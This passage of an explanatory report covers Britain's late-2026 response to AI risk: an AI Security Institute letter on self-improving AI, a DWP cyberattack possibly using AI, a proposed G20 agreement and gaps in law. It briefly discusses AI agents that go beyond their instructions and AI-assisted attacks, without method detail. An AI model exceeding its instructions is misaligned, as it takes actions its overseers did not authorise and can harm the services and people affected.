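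This was a much better source than the company heads' statements behind von der Leyen's 2025 speech, because the institute tests the models itself. However, it is not completely independent of the industry. The institute's chief technology officer, who also advises the prime minister on AI, once led OpenAI's governance team, and Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before his statement. But the letter's warning about self-improvement is consistent with METR's finding that AI was probably speeding up research at Anthropic, though Davidson's doubt about whether the acceleration will continue applies too.

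Burnham read the directors' uncertainty aloud to MPs, but he was less careful in the press release, which states that AI was advancing "much faster than anyone expected". This is wrong, because events in the *AI 2027* story moved even faster. The claim also makes it too easy to excuse earlier governments for failing to foresee the pace.

### Forecasts or incidents?

Besides the directors' letter, Burnham had in mind a cyberattack that had forced DWP services offline the week before. He thought its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI, although the investigation was still under way. He also said that Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, though some of the reported increase may have come from investigators looking harder for signs of AI.

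| Date in 2026 | Action | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| June | US access framework and export controls on Anthropic | Not disclosed |
| 2 August | EU enforcement powers begin | Date set by the AI Act |
| 12 October | UK measures on cyber defence and AI agents | Warnings from company staff, and incidents in testing |
| 30 November | Burnham's call for a G20 agreement, and reviews of government cyber defences | The institute's letter and the DWP attack |

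Forecasts seem to have shaped Burnham's diplomacy, while the attack seems to have shaped his new measures at home. The G20 proposal is about AI that might one day improve itself. After the attack, he ordered an urgent investigation, an expert review of the DWP and a rapid check of every department's cyber defences. Barker (2026) reports in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that on 2 December Narayan advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience".

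Public attention probably also mattered. Burnham found it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as a political issue since July. The danger had grown too, but voters' interest would give a prime minister reason to act even if his forecast had not changed.

Waiting for an incident is sometimes reasonable, because incidents show officials what fails, and rules written too early may address the wrong problem. But waiting is hard to defend when a measure is cheap and would help against many dangers, as checking every department's defences would. Ministers could have seen the value of that check before the attack on the DWP. Whether the delay did harm, the remaining criterion of those set out earlier, is still unknown. The investigation may show whether an earlier check would have stopped the attack.

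The case that the government acted too late is stronger for AI agents that go beyond their instructions. The Lords committee asked for warning signs of catastrophic risks in February 2024, but by October 2026 the government was only beginning to plan its response to a serious incident. Such a plan takes little more than the time of a few officials, who could have written a first version before agents were widely used and improved it as they learned more.

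### What was still missing in December

In December, the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how well the British state works, still regarded the state's preparations for AI as incomplete. Its *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* (2026) considers what Burnham's government could do to manage the risks.

The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require providers of essential services, such as health, energy and water, to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It did not yet apply to government services like those the DWP provides. After the attack, ministers promised an amendment, but it would only commit them to review whether the rules should cover government services.

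Britain also had no law requiring AI companies to submit their best models for testing. Narayan told Parliament that officials had spent several weeks working with the companies and the American government to "retain access" before release. They succeeded, but an institute that has to negotiate for access could lose it in a dispute with a company or with Washington. In November 2024 Lord Vallance had promised binding requirements for the most advanced developers. Two years later he was chairing the prime minister's AI Taskforce, and the government had still not committed to new AI laws. Khan said Burnham's proposals were principles, not laws.

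The planned G20 agreement may also come too late. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in Manchester in November 2027, and the AI Security Institute is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. If the time horizons METR measures keep doubling about every 110 days, AI will be able to complete tasks roughly ten times as long by the Manchester summit.
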